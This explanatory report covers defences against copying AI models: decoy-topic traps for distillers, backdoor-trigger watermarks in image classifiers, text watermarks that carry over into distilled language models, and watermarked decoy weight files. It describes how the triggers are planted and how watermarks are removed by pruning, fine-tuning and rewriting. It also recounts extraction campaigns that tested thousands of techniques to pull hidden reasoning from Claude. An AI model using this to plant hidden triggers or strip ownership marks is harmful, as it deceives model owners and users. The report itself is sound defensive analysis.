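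Dai and Dong also simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries and again found no false alarms, but the formula cannot produce a score above 0.57 in a session that short. Their heaviest simulated user, a student who asks 100 quick questions about definitions, also caused no false alarms. A student who pasted in 100 full exam questions might cause some, because such questions are long and often ask "which of the following" is correct. From the 72nd question onwards, each long question with that wording would pass the threshold.

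The detector flagged 15% of the sessions in which the copier imitated ordinary exam questions, and this is the best evidence about heavy users. A hospital or a tutoring company might send similar questions in similar numbers for legitimate reasons, and a detector that uses only the text and timing would have little basis for distinguishing them from the copier.

### Customers flagged by mistake

A customer wrongly flagged by Knowledge Trap still gets the normal answer, followed by an extra sentence of about 25 tokens. This is a milder penalty than a ban. Dai and Dong defend it by arguing that everything in the graph is true and that legitimate users get unmodified answers.

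The first claim covers the prepared facts but not the hints that lead to them, and the second is false for anyone the detector flags by mistake. One hint template is "this mechanism shares similarities with", followed by the planted topic. The defence is supposed to choose the unvisited topic with the most links, but every topic has exactly three, so the choice is effectively arbitrary. The procedure also doesn't check whether the similarity exists. A doctor who asks about a drug could read, in an otherwise reliable answer, that it works like some forgotten theory.

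Secrecy makes this unfairness worse, because customers who receive misleading hints don't know it and so can't complain, as they could if they lost access. An operator could reduce the unfairness by writing hints that make no claim about the question, disclosing in its terms that it may add irrelevant material, and not using hints in medical or legal services. Disclosure would help copiers little, since the paper is already public and they would still have to recognise each hint.

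Planned successors would do more harm to users flagged by mistake. Dong's *Project Summary* describes a system that would identify copiers across many accounts, give them highly variable answers, and feed them faulty reasoning that ends in the right conclusion. The aim is to damage the copied model in a way its maker cannot trace. A student flagged by mistake would learn from bad explanations and have no sign of the problem, because the final answers would be correct.

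NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises developers to subtly change their responses to suspected copiers. It also says that the accused companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

### The scale of real copying

The Knowledge Trap experiments allowed attackers at most 2,000 queries. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes much larger campaigns against Claude and attributes each one with high confidence to a Chinese company.

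| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic, which is making the accusations and competes with the companies it names, but its evidence goes well beyond query volume. For the campaigns it disclosed in February, Anthropic cited shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence of who sent the queries and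 why, but evidence that a particular model learned from the answers is harder for an outsider to check.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, or about 35 a second. At that rate, a copier could visit all 1,500 topics in one of Knowledge Trap's graphs in 43 seconds. Dai and Dong expect larger graphs to absorb more queries. At their price for medical topics, 151 million topics would cost about $455,000 in fees. A large developer could afford that, but there probably aren't that many obscure medical facts.

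Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of only 56 per account. Even if each account had sent all its requests in one session, the average account would not have reached the 72nd query, the earliest that Knowledge Trap's formula can flag.

A larger obstacle is that these companies mostly wanted examples of reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, rather than facts. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. In February, Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek used Claude to grade other answers so that the grades could guide its own model's training. A program that collects such material doesn't need to pick its next question from names in the last answer.

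Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies, while Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations. Because real people wrote these requests to get answers, their content cannot reveal the copying. They most resemble the queries of a copier who imitates ordinary questions, against whom Knowledge Trap had little or no effect. Hints would also reach the wrong people, such as Moonshot customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model.

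OpenAI described a similar shift in a February 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved from collecting reasoning to longer processes that also generate and clean data. The article adds that the American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

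A trap for programs that collect facts could still protect a smaller target, such as a company's specialised medical model, against a competitor with one account and a few hundred dollars. Dai and Dong tested a similar case. For the large campaigns, the useful signals were links between accounts, which Knowledge Trap does not use.

### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Anthropic describes several defences against model copying, none of which uses decoys. It runs classifiers to detect extraction, tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation, and asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Claude also summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training other models.

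People who copy models test these defences before relying on a method. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This testing is reconnaissance against the model itself, and operators might benefit from planting bait at this stage. Customers have little reason to try thousands of ways to obtain hidden reasoning, although safety researchers might.

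In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. alex000kim (2026) found a setting in it called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC, which is the closest sign that a developer has built decoy content. When the setting is on, Claude Code signals Anthropic's server to add fake tool definitions to the request. Trend Micro also describes the feature as a way to stop competitors from training on the traffic. A copier who trained an agent on this traffic might teach it to call tools that don't exist.

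Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The leaked code includes a request for decoys, but it doesn't show how often the server supplied them or whether they ever appeared in a copy. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed using decoy content against copiers.

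## HoneypotNet and Neural Honeytrace: marks that pass into a copied model

To show that a particular model learned from the answers, the owner needs a mark in them that carries over into the copy during training, because query logs cannot provide this evidence. HoneypotNet and Neural Honeytrace attempt this for image classifiers, and text watermarks can do it, less reliably, for language models.

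### How a copy learns a response it never saw

A classifier often returns a probability for every category instead of a single label. For a photograph of a dog, it might return 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% truck. A copier who trains a surrogate to reproduce all three numbers gets more information from each query than from the label "dog" alone, including how much the picture resembles a truck.

A defender can hide a mark in the smaller probabilities. The defender picks a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and a target category, here "truck". The protected model then raises the truck probability slightly whenever an image shares features with the trigger, so its answer for the dog might be dog 88%, cat 7% and truck 5%. After training on thousands of such answers, the surrogate has learned to associate these features with "truck", although the copier never sent an image containing the square.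 When the defender later shows the surrogate the whole trigger, all of these features appear at once and it answers "truck".

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Neural Honeytrace* and checked it on an older watermark, EWE. As they gradually covered part of an image with the trigger, the target category's probability rose gradually too. The images a copier would send showed a similar trend.

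### HoneypotNet step by step

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model's owner cannot tell copiers from customers, cannot alter the images they send, and may no longer have the model's training data. The model therefore gives everyone the same slightly altered answers.

The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the final layer turns the features into probabilities. Wang and colleagues replace only the final layer, which is small and takes little compute to train, with what they call a honeypot layer. They then repeat three steps 30 times.

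HoneypotNet first simulates a theft. It sends the protected model images from a set of 5,000 web photographs and trains a small "shadow" model on the answers. The shadow model stands in for the thief's copy, which the owner cannot see.

Next they find a trigger by adjusting the pixels of a small square until pasting it onto almost any image makes the shadow model classify that image as the target category.

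Finally, HoneypotNet adjusts the honeypot layer so that it classifies ordinary images as before but assigns the target category to any image containing the square. In the next round, a shadow model trained on the adjusted layer's outputs should be easier to trigger.

The honeypot layer has to minimise the average, over many images x, of

L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), t)

F(x) is the original model's answer, H(x) the protected model's answer, δ the trigger and t the target category. L is the loss, measured here against the desired answer. The left term keeps the protected model's ordinary answers close to the original's, and the right term trains it to answer t when the trigger is present.

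Two conditions connect the trigger to the theft. The shadow model S must imitate the protected model as closely as it can, by minimising L(S(x), H(x)). The trigger δ must make S output the target t, by minimising L(S(x + δ), t). Each part depends on the others, so Wang and colleagues improve them in turn.

The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on almost any image. Copying tends to lose behaviour unrelated to the model's main task, so an arbitrary planted response might not reach the surrogate. But models that do the same task often share weaknesses, so a trigger built on a weakness is more likely to work on the surrogate too.

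### How often the trigger worked on copies

Wang and colleagues protected classifiers for four image datasets and copied each with five extraction attacks, allowing 30,000 queries per copy. The attacks used images from ImageNet, a large public dataset. All of them trained the copies on the classifiers' output probabilities except BlackBox Dissector, which used only the labels. The trigger worked on 56.99% to 92.35% of images, depending on the attack and the dataset. The table gives the results for one attack, KnockoffNets.

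| Images | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy, no defence | Accuracy of copy, HoneypotNet | Trigger success on copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 categories) | 91.56% | 82.96% | 82.28% | 59.35% |
| CIFAR100 (100 categories) | 71.57% | 52.66% | 50.59% | 85.71% |
| CUBS200 (200 bird species) | 78.44% | 61.25% | 60.04% | 78.31% |
| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 77.11% | 73.25% | 69.03% | 79.13% |

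The defence lowered a copy's accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points across the five attacks, and the four largest drops were all on Caltech256. Wang and colleagues infer from the copies' accuracy that the defence does little harm to customers of the protected model. This evidence is indirect, and they plot the protected model's own accuracy only for CIFAR10.

The top figure of 92.35% came from a copy of the bird classifier that few people would want, because it identified only 30.5% of ordinary bird pictures correctly. The range also comes from copies that used the same network design as the owner's model. With other designs, success on CIFAR10 ranged from 51.68% to 97.16%.

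### What an innocent model scores

To test a suspect model, the owner pastes the trigger onto images and measures how often the model outputs the target category. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a rate above a threshold, such as 10%, as strong evidence of copying.

For a task with ten equally common categories, chance alone produces a score of 10%, and a model that guesses at random would exceed that in nearly half of all tests. An accurate, unmarked classifier would also score about 10% if the owner used images from every category, because one image in ten belongs to the target category. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by leaving out that category's images. Copies of the unprotected models then scored at most 1.99%, and copies of the protected ones scored at least 52.29%. A threshold of 30% would have separated the two groups just as well and left much more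 room for error.

However, the low scores come from copies of the same original models, and Wang and colleagues did not test independently trained models. This gap is serious because the trigger exploits a weakness that many models may share. On CIFAR10, triggers larger than six by six pixels also worked on the original classifier, which had no honeypot layer. An independent model might also respond to them, and its developer would then face a false accusation of theft.

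*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported how unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers scored on the tests for four watermarks. The averages ranged from 0.96% to 17.53%, so a fixed 10% threshold would have wrongly flagged an unmarked model on one of the four tests. The owner therefore has to measure how independent models respond to the particular trigger before accusing anyone.

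### Proving ownership and disabling the copy

Wang and colleagues also propose a "reverse attack", in which an owner who has confirmed a theft uses the trigger to force wrong answers from the copy. They expect this to make the thief abandon it. Unlike the ownership test, which only sends the copy some extra images, the reverse attack spoils answers that other people are relying on.

Those people may not know that the model is stolen. Suppose a company buys a traffic-sign classifier from a reseller and installs it in delivery vans. If the trigger also worked as a sticker, which Wang and colleagues did not test, anyone who put it on a stop sign could make a van misread the sign and endanger the driver and people in the road. The same objection applies to honeypots that hack back.

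The owner also can't control who has the trigger. Presenting it in a public dispute would reveal it, and anybody with the copy could search for a square with the same effect. Wang and colleagues tried one method of detecting hidden triggers and one of pruning them away, and neither had much effect. That helps an owner who wants lasting evidence, but it also means that a careful buyer of the copy might not find the weakness in time.

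Anyone who learns HoneypotNet's trigger can fool the owner's live service until the owner replaces the honeypot layer. Wang and colleagues state that the method creates no extra risk for the original model, because the planted weakness is only in the honeypot layer, but the owner deploys that layer and trains it to respond to the trigger. Smaller models that customers train on the answers with permission would also have the weakness.

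### How Neural Honeytrace marks answers without training

Neural Honeytrace, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adds a mark by editing each answer before it is sent, without changing the model. The owner can change the mark or switch it off at any time.

The owner first makes trigger images by splicing together pictures from two categories. When a query arrives, the software compares its features with those of the trigger images and calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then blends two sets of scores:

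marked scores = (1 − s^α) × normal scores + s^α × target scores

The target scores are the model's scores for a real picture of the target category. The exponent α is greater than 1, so a low similarity has little effect. If α is 2, a similarity of 0.3 gives the target scores a weight of 9%, and a similarity of 0.9 gives them 81%. When the model is at least 95% confident in its normal answer, the software squares the similarity s first, which weakens the mark further. This protects customers more than copiers, because the model usually recognises customers' pictures, while copiers often have to use unrelated ones.

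The software also replaces some answers outright, with probability s^β, where β is another exponent above 1. If β is 2, it labels about nine in every 100 images with a similarity of 0.3 as the target. No single label reveals the mark, but a surrogate trained on thousands of them learns that images resembling the trigger belong to the target category unusually often.

Xu and colleagues tested ten extraction attacks, several of which try to remove defensive changes from the answers. The table compares the trigger's success on the resulting copies with that of MEA-Defender, which they rated the best of four earlier watermarks.

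| Images | Neural Honeytrace, average | Neural Honeytrace, worst attack | MEA-Defender, average | MEA-Defender, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 36.6% | 41.7% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 40.1% | 20.4% | 22.7% | 8.2% |
| CUB-200 | 44.1% | 25.6% | 53.5% | 4.0% |

The improvement is mostly in the worst cases, which matter most if copiers expect a watermark. A copier with examples of both marked and unmarked answers could still cut the watermark's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 11.8%, but the resulting copy was only 64% accurate.

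Neural Honeytrace needs no training, but it gives some customers wrong answers. On bird pictures, the protected model was 80.1% accurate, about 2 to 2.5 points below models carrying other watermarks. The gap was much larger for copies made with the simplest attack, which were 42.6% accurate, compared with 73% to 74% for copies of the other marked models. The method therefore damages copies as well as marking them, and an honest customer with unusual photographs could receive some of the same bad labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the owner needs a better way to distinguish honest customers from copiers. Their confidence rule also fails if the copier has the original training images. On CIFAR-10, a copier with those images got a model that was 89.4% accurate, and the trigger worked on it only 29.2% of the time.

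### The 1,857 queries

Xu and colleagues' best-known result is that Neural Honeytrace needs 1,857 queries to prove ownership in the worst case, while MEA-Defender needs 193,252. They allow one false accusation in 10,000 and one missed copy in 100, and at those rates their formula reduces to

queries = 77.3 ÷ d²

where d is the trigger's success rate. A rate of 20.4% gives 1,857 and a rate of 2% gives 193,252. The hundredfold saving therefore comes from a tenfold difference between the lowest success rate of each method.

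The introduction to the same paper reports a drop from 12,000 queries to 200, which is closer to the figure in the ICML abstract of *Neural Honeytrace*, "as low as 2%" of the queries existing methods need. The formula also uses the success rate, whereas a standard test would divide the difference between marked and unmarked models by the spread of the results. The formula ranks the methods correctly if unmarked models score near zero, but it isn't reliable enough for planning a real test.

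### Removing the marks

A thief can alter a copied model before deploying it. Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests of watermarks underestimated this risk because they used poorly suited removal methods. Their removal attack lowered trigger success by at least 88.79 percentage points on every watermark and backdoor they tested. The table shows the effect on marked CIFAR-10 models.

| Watermark | Unmarked model | Marked model | After removal |
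|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.53% | 99.88% | 8.75% |
| MBW | 10.00% | 100% | 4.00% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96% | 96.50% | 7.64% |
| Blend | 1.53% | 99.95% | 9.80% |

The attack never lowered accuracy by more than 1.15 points. In the figures Xiao and colleagues report, it pushed only two of the four models' scores below that of an unmarked model, though they write that it did so for all four. The other two, MEA-Defender and Blend, still scored several times as high as an unmarked model. With enough queries, an owner might detect that difference, but a fixed 10% threshold would flag none of the four.

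Xiao and colleagues did not test HoneypotNet or Neural Honeytrace, but there are reasons to doubt that their marks would survive the newer attack. Both plant the same general kind of mark, a pattern that changes an image's label, and Neural Honeytrace borrows its spliced triggers from MEA-Defender. Neural Honeytrace did survive a pruning method called CLP, but this is little reassurance, because CLP also left EWE and MEA-Defender at 95.6% each, and the newer attack brought both below 9%.

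Xiao and colleagues also propose a replacement, the Class-Feature Watermark, which teaches the model an extra category made up of assorted images from outside its normal task. The owner then checks whether a suspect model still groups those images together. The researchers report that at least 70.15% of the mark survives copying followed by removal, but their results include a copy that scored 64.67%, still far above the 6.67% to 15.39% scored by unmarked models. Unlike Neural Honeytrace, this method requires the owner to retrain the model. It lowered accuracy by no more than 0.4 points on four of five tasks and by 2.7 on the other. The same researchers built the attack and the defence, so the defence needs outside testing, which exposed flaws in the trapdoor defences of 2020.

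### Interfaces that return only a label

Many services return only the top category. Xu and colleagues argue that a single label cannot also carry a mark. A choice among ten categories conveys about 3.3 bits, and the ordinary answer uses all of them, while they estimate that the similarity score needs about five more. This shortage could explain why EWE scored 0% on CIFAR-100 when the copier used only labels.

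The argument doesn't fit every result. On bird pictures, MEA-Defender's success rose from 69.4% to 97.6% when the copier switched from probabilities to labels, and HoneypotNet scored at least 78.59% against the label-only attack. A pattern can be spread across a set of 30,000 labels, and Neural Honeytrace relies on this when it replaces labels at random. With labels alone, its trigger worked on 38.6% to 76.4% of images. Class probabilities make the mark easier to pass on, but ignoring them isn't enough to avoid it.

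HoneypotNet and Neural Honeytrace don't apply directly to an interface that returns only text, because both push answers towards one category from a fixed list and a chatbot has no such list. Dai and Dong included HoneypotNet in their language-model comparison, where it had little effect. Xu and colleagues leave generative models to future work but expect these models' larger outputs to carry more of a mark. A paragraph contains hundreds of choices between tokens, and text watermarks already use these choices to carry a mark.

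### How a text watermark works

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The model then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

Suppose "windy" and "wet" are equally likely, and the key gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Their values are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the model writes "windy". If "wet" had a probability of 90% and "windy" 10%, the values would be 0.36 for "wet" and 0.35 for "windy", so the model would write "wet". Averaged over many keys, each word appears as often as it would without the watermark, so readers don't notice it. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen tokens have suspiciously high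 numbers. A surrogate trained on enough of this text may learn the same preferences, in which case researchers call the watermark "radioactive".

Claude now has a watermark of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026), it is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in Gemini. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act and does not mention using it to detect copied models.

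The watermark carries nothing that identifies a customer, so finding it in a copied model would not reveal which accounts collected the answers. It is also weaker in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer free choices, and code was one of the targets of the large copying campaigns. The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic has described all took place by the end of July, before it announced the watermark.

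### Whether text watermarks survive distillation

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported discouraging results from small surrogate models trained on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs. When the watermark's effect on each token depended on only the one preceding token, 30,000 tokens of the surrogate's text were enough to identify SynthID-Text beyond reasonable doubt. When it depended on the two preceding tokens, the watermark was undetectable even in a million tokens, because a longer context gives the surrogate many more combinations to learn and fewer examples of each. Two of the methods tested for removing inherited watermarks also reduced detection to the level of unmarked models, one of them with no real loss of ability.

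A year later, *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that all three watermarks it tested passed into a copied model, including SynthID-Text with a window of three tokens. The copy had three billion parameters and was trained on mathematical reasoning from a model with 14 billion. But the test used the copy's weights and the exact text it was trained on, which an owner would rarely get from a thief. Although the two studies also used different models and tasks, their results most likely differ because the watermark in the earlier study's copy was too faint to detect in its output.

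In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) narrowed that gap with a test that needs only text from the suspect model. They collect about a million tokens of the suspect's answers. They also have the original model answer similar questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys never used in service. They then use a small separate model to measure how training on each set of answers would shift its parameters. After removing the shifts that any mathematical text would cause, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their shifts match the suspect's.

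If the suspect never learned from the watermarked answers, the real key is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. The number of decoy keys therefore sets the false-alarm rate, and the owner doesn't have to guess a threshold, as they would with HoneypotNet. An owner who tested 1,000 innocent models would still expect to accuse one.

At that false-alarm rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 copies with the shortest of three watermark windows and 45% with the longest. The best earlier method that uses only text detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. In a smaller trial, the test detected SynthID-Text in 78% of 50 copies at the longest window. The copies it missed had mostly failed to learn the mathematics, so an owner has little reason to pursue them.

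At the longest window, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark, and it needed about 75% to catch more than nine copies in ten. The experiments used only 1,900 training examples, so these percentages may change at a larger scale, but a developer who mixes Claude's answers into a much bigger collection might escape detection. A developer whose web data happens to include a few marked answers should also avoid being flagged, but one who innocently trained on a public dataset made up mostly of Claude's text could be.

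Detection also depends on what the owner asks the suspected copy about. At the longest window and a 1% false-alarm rate, Chang and colleagues detected 83% of one group of copies using questions from the dataset the copies were trained on, 10% using simpler school mathematics, and 1% using general conversation.

Further training is the easiest way to hide the watermark, though reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, left the copies detectable. Ordinary training on unmarked reasoning text cut the text-only test's detection rate to 1%, even at the shortest window, and made the copies more accurate. A test with access to the weights and the original training text still found the watermark in 82% of these copies. Rewriting the answers before training on them also hid the watermark from the text-only test. An owner who suspects a capable developer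 may therefore need access to the weights, probably through a court.

Other work suggests that marks can pass into a new model trained on a marked model's output or on its token probabilities. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) deals with a thief who steals a marked model's weights and trains a new model on its output to disguise the theft. It reports that about 80% of the new models' texts still carried a detectable mark, against 1.4% or less for models trained on unmarked output. In *MarkTune* (2025), a student model learned from the original's token probabilities, and detection fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%. However, the student was the same size as the original, while a thief would often want a smaller model, and most commercial interfaces would not supply the full probabilities.

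Someone copying a model may not need its text, only the grades it gives to answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected such grades from Claude. Grades contain no words to watermark, but *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark them so that a model trained on them comes to prefer certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The mark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

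## Decoy weight files that can be recognised after theft

A thief who copies a model's weight files doesn't need to query the model, so bait topics and marked answers can't reveal the theft. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects this kind of theft to become more tempting because stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get at its models in other ways.

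RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security and recommends honeypots at the third, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. Opening the files sets off an alert. If the fake copy also carries a watermark, the owner can also detect the theft when the file turns up elsewhere. RAND adds that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

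### What the file contains

The owner first has to decide what a thief will find on running the decoy.

| Contents | Convincing when run? | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in the right format | No | Nothing |
| A public model with a mark added | Yes, unless the thief recognises the original | Almost nothing |
| A retired internal model with a mark added | Yes | An older model and clues to how the company works |
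| A marked copy of the current model | Yes | The current model |

A decoy file of random numbers is enough for an access alert, but a watermark in it would be useless because nobody will release a model that doesn't work. A copy of the current model gives thieves another place to steal it from. Even a retired model has some value to a competitor, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). A modified public model is probably the best compromise for most owners.

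The decoy should have the name, format, dates and size of a real model. Matching the size costs the most, since model weights take up several terabytes, according to Anthropic. But a large decoy also wastes the thief's time if the owner limits how fast data can leave the network, as Anthropic does. A thief who could send out 100 gigabytes a day without being noticed would need 20 days to steal a two-terabyte decoy.

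The decoy's location also has to be plausible. RAND recommends the decoy at a security level where it also tells companies to keep weights in a few central places and prevent staff from making extra copies. A stray copy on a neglected server would break those rules. An intruder might assume that someone made a mistake, but one who has read RAND's advice might suspect a decoy.

Encryption poses a similar problem, because RAND expects companies to encrypt stored weights, and an unencrypted file may look suspicious. If the owner encrypts the decoy, the decryption key can serve as a honeytoken. Someone who copies the file and then requests its key has shown much clearer intent than someone who only opened a folder. But a thief who never gets the key can't run the decoy, so its watermark will never appear.

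### Alerts when someone opens or loads it

The storage system can record who read a decoy file, from which machine, and how much they read. A program that catalogues files may read only the first few kilobytes, while a thief needs nearly all of it. A complete read followed by a large transfer out of the network is good evidence that someone stole the decoy.

Routine maintenance can also read the whole file. A nightly backup and a weekly virus scan would open it 417 times a year. Over ten years, that would produce more than 4,000 false alerts, and a single theft would be easy to miss among them. The owner could ignore alerts from the accounts that run these jobs, but an intruder who took over the backup account could then copy the decoy unnoticed. It is safer to ignore only reads by one account, on one machine, at the scheduled time, writing to the usual destination. The owner could also leave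 the decoy out of the backups, which avoids creating a second copy that nobody is watching. The owner can check that the alert still works by opening the file every month or so.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a way to trigger an alert when someone loads a stolen model file. It uses Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. The owner adds a short piece of code that looks up a unique internet address, and a monitoring service reports the lookup. The model otherwise works normally. The alert may come months after someone copies the file, and the unique address shows which planted copy they took.

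A thief can avoid this alert by loading the model on a computer with no internet connection. NVIDIA prefers newer formats such as safetensors, which hold the parameters without executable code, so a Pickle file may look out of place at a company that has switched to them. NVIDIA also suggests that the code could collect details about the computer it runs on, which would bring the decoy closer to hacking back.

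### Who knows about the decoy

RAND recommends that most employees not know which honeypots are in use or be able to look them up. A few people outside the security team may still need to know. Whoever maintains the backups has to set up the exemption. RAND also tells companies to search their networks regularly for unauthorised copies of the weights, and an employee who found the decoy in such a search without knowing what it was might delete it or tell colleagues about it.

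Even a secret decoy won't fool employees who work with the weights every day, because they can see which file the production service loads. Anthropic's May 2025 security report also excludes these insiders from the thieves its model-weight protections are meant to stop. A decoy is more likely to catch an outside intruder or an employee from another department.

Before planting the file, the owner should also deposit a sealed record of it and its watermark with a third party. Otherwise a suspect could argue that the owner examined the suspect's model and then invented a test to match it. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin) treats forging a watermark and overwriting a genuine one as separate threats.

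### Twenty secret questions

One way to mark the decoy is to train it on secret pairs of triggers and responses, a method that *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes as early and widely used. A trigger might be a question about which town hosted a chess congress that never took place. The owner picks the answer from a list of 100 towns, and an unmarked model would give the same answer only by chance.

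Suppose the decoy has 20 such triggers, and an innocent model matches each of them 1% of the time. If the matches are independent, the chance of exactly five is

15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.00000133

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five triggers from 20. Adding the chances of six or more brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

That is strong evidence against a single suspect, but an owner who doesn't know where the decoy went may test every model they can find. Among 10,000 innocent models, the chance that at least one passes is about 1.4%. Requiring six matches would reduce that chance to about one in 2,900.

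The probability that a match is true also depends on how likely the decoy was to be among the models tested. If there is a 1% chance that it is among the 10,000 models, the test will produce on average 0.010 true matches and 0.014 false ones, so a match is more likely to be false than true. If an access alert has already raised that chance to 50%, a match is about 97% likely to be true.

The calculation is wrong if the matches are correlated. Suppose the owner wrote the triggers as four groups of five similar questions, with one answer for each group. A model that matches one answer in a group by chance will probably match all five, which is enough to pass the test. The chance of a false match rises from 1.4 in a million to 3.9%, and about 390 of the 10,000 innocent models would pass.

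Shared ancestry can have a similar effect. Suppose the decoy began as a public model, and the owner chose answers that this model already tended to give. If 100 of the 10,000 models descend from the public model and each gives half the expected answers, about 99 of those 100 would pass.

The owner can prevent both problems by choosing each trigger's answer independently at random from that trigger's own list of 100. Any model made without the decoy then has at most a 1% chance of matching each trigger, and matching one makes it no more likely to match another, whatever answers the model tends to give. This is much easier than measuring the false-match rate. To confirm a rate of 1.4 in a million, the owner would need to test about two million models made without the decoy and find no false matches.

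The owner also has to fix the procedure in advance. If they repeat each question until they have five different answers and count any match, the chance of a false match on each trigger rises to 5%, and about 26 of the 10,000 innocent models would pass.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps" for secret training methods, in which each group of employees receives a slightly different version. The same idea would work for weights if each decoy had a different set of answers, which would show which copy leaked. But testing 10,000 models against ten sets takes 100,000 comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one false match to about 13%. Requiring six matches lowers it to 0.3%.

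### Testing a suspect with and without its weights

If the suspect model is available only through an interface, the owner has to ask it the 20 questions, and the service may interfere with the answers by filtering out strange questions or adding its own instructions. A mark that works in the laboratory may therefore fail in a finished product, so *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) includes tests with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

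If the owner can inspect the suspected copy's weights, the triggers may not be needed. An unaltered copy will match the decoy byte for byte, and a lightly altered one will still have parameters much closer to the decoy's than separate training would produce. But if the decoy began as a public model, every other model derived from that public model will also resemble the decoy, so the owner has to look for the particular changes made to the decoy.

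A decoy model never answers customers, so nobody could have learned its responses by querying it or by training on text from the web. A genuine match therefore means that the suspect model came from the decoy file or from something made with it. This is an advantage over marks that pass into a copy through a model's answers. Like other marks, though, a decoy's mark doesn't show who took the file.

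### Compression, fine-tuning and merging

A thief may alter the file without knowing it is marked, but the test tolerates some damage. If the triggers fail independently and each still has a 50% chance of working, the decoy passes the test 99% of the time. The pass rate falls to 59% if each trigger has a 25% chance of working, and to 4% if each has a 10% chance.

The first change to a stolen file is likely to be compression. RAND warns that a thief might copy only four bits of each parameter, since models still work fairly well at that precision and the file is much smaller. Marks seem to survive this kind of compression, called quantization, quite well. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detection remained effective after 16-bit models were quantized, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks still worked. *EditMark* (2025)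 claims only "a certain degree" of robustness.

A thief can try to erase a watermark by pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a network, but heavy pruning also damages the model. In tests of the invariant-based watermark, removing more than 30% of the neurons did so much damage that losing the mark hardly mattered. Milder pruning can still weaken some marks. *CTCC* (2025) pruned models by 10% and 20% and found that a rival mark, ProFlingo, held up poorly, although it held up better against fine-tuning and merging.

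The results for fine-tuning (further training) are more mixed. Most of the Prompt2Fingerprint models kept their marks after training on general instructions or medical conversations, but some methods in the *EverTracer* (2025) comparison scored 0% after fine-tuning. These tests also mostly involve ordinary training, not attempts to remove a mark. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MEraser, which targets planted triggers while keeping the model useful. Xiao and colleagues removed marks from image classifiers, which is another reason to expect that a thief who suspects a mark could remove it.

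Merging blends the parameters of two models:

merged = α × decoy + (1 − α) × other model

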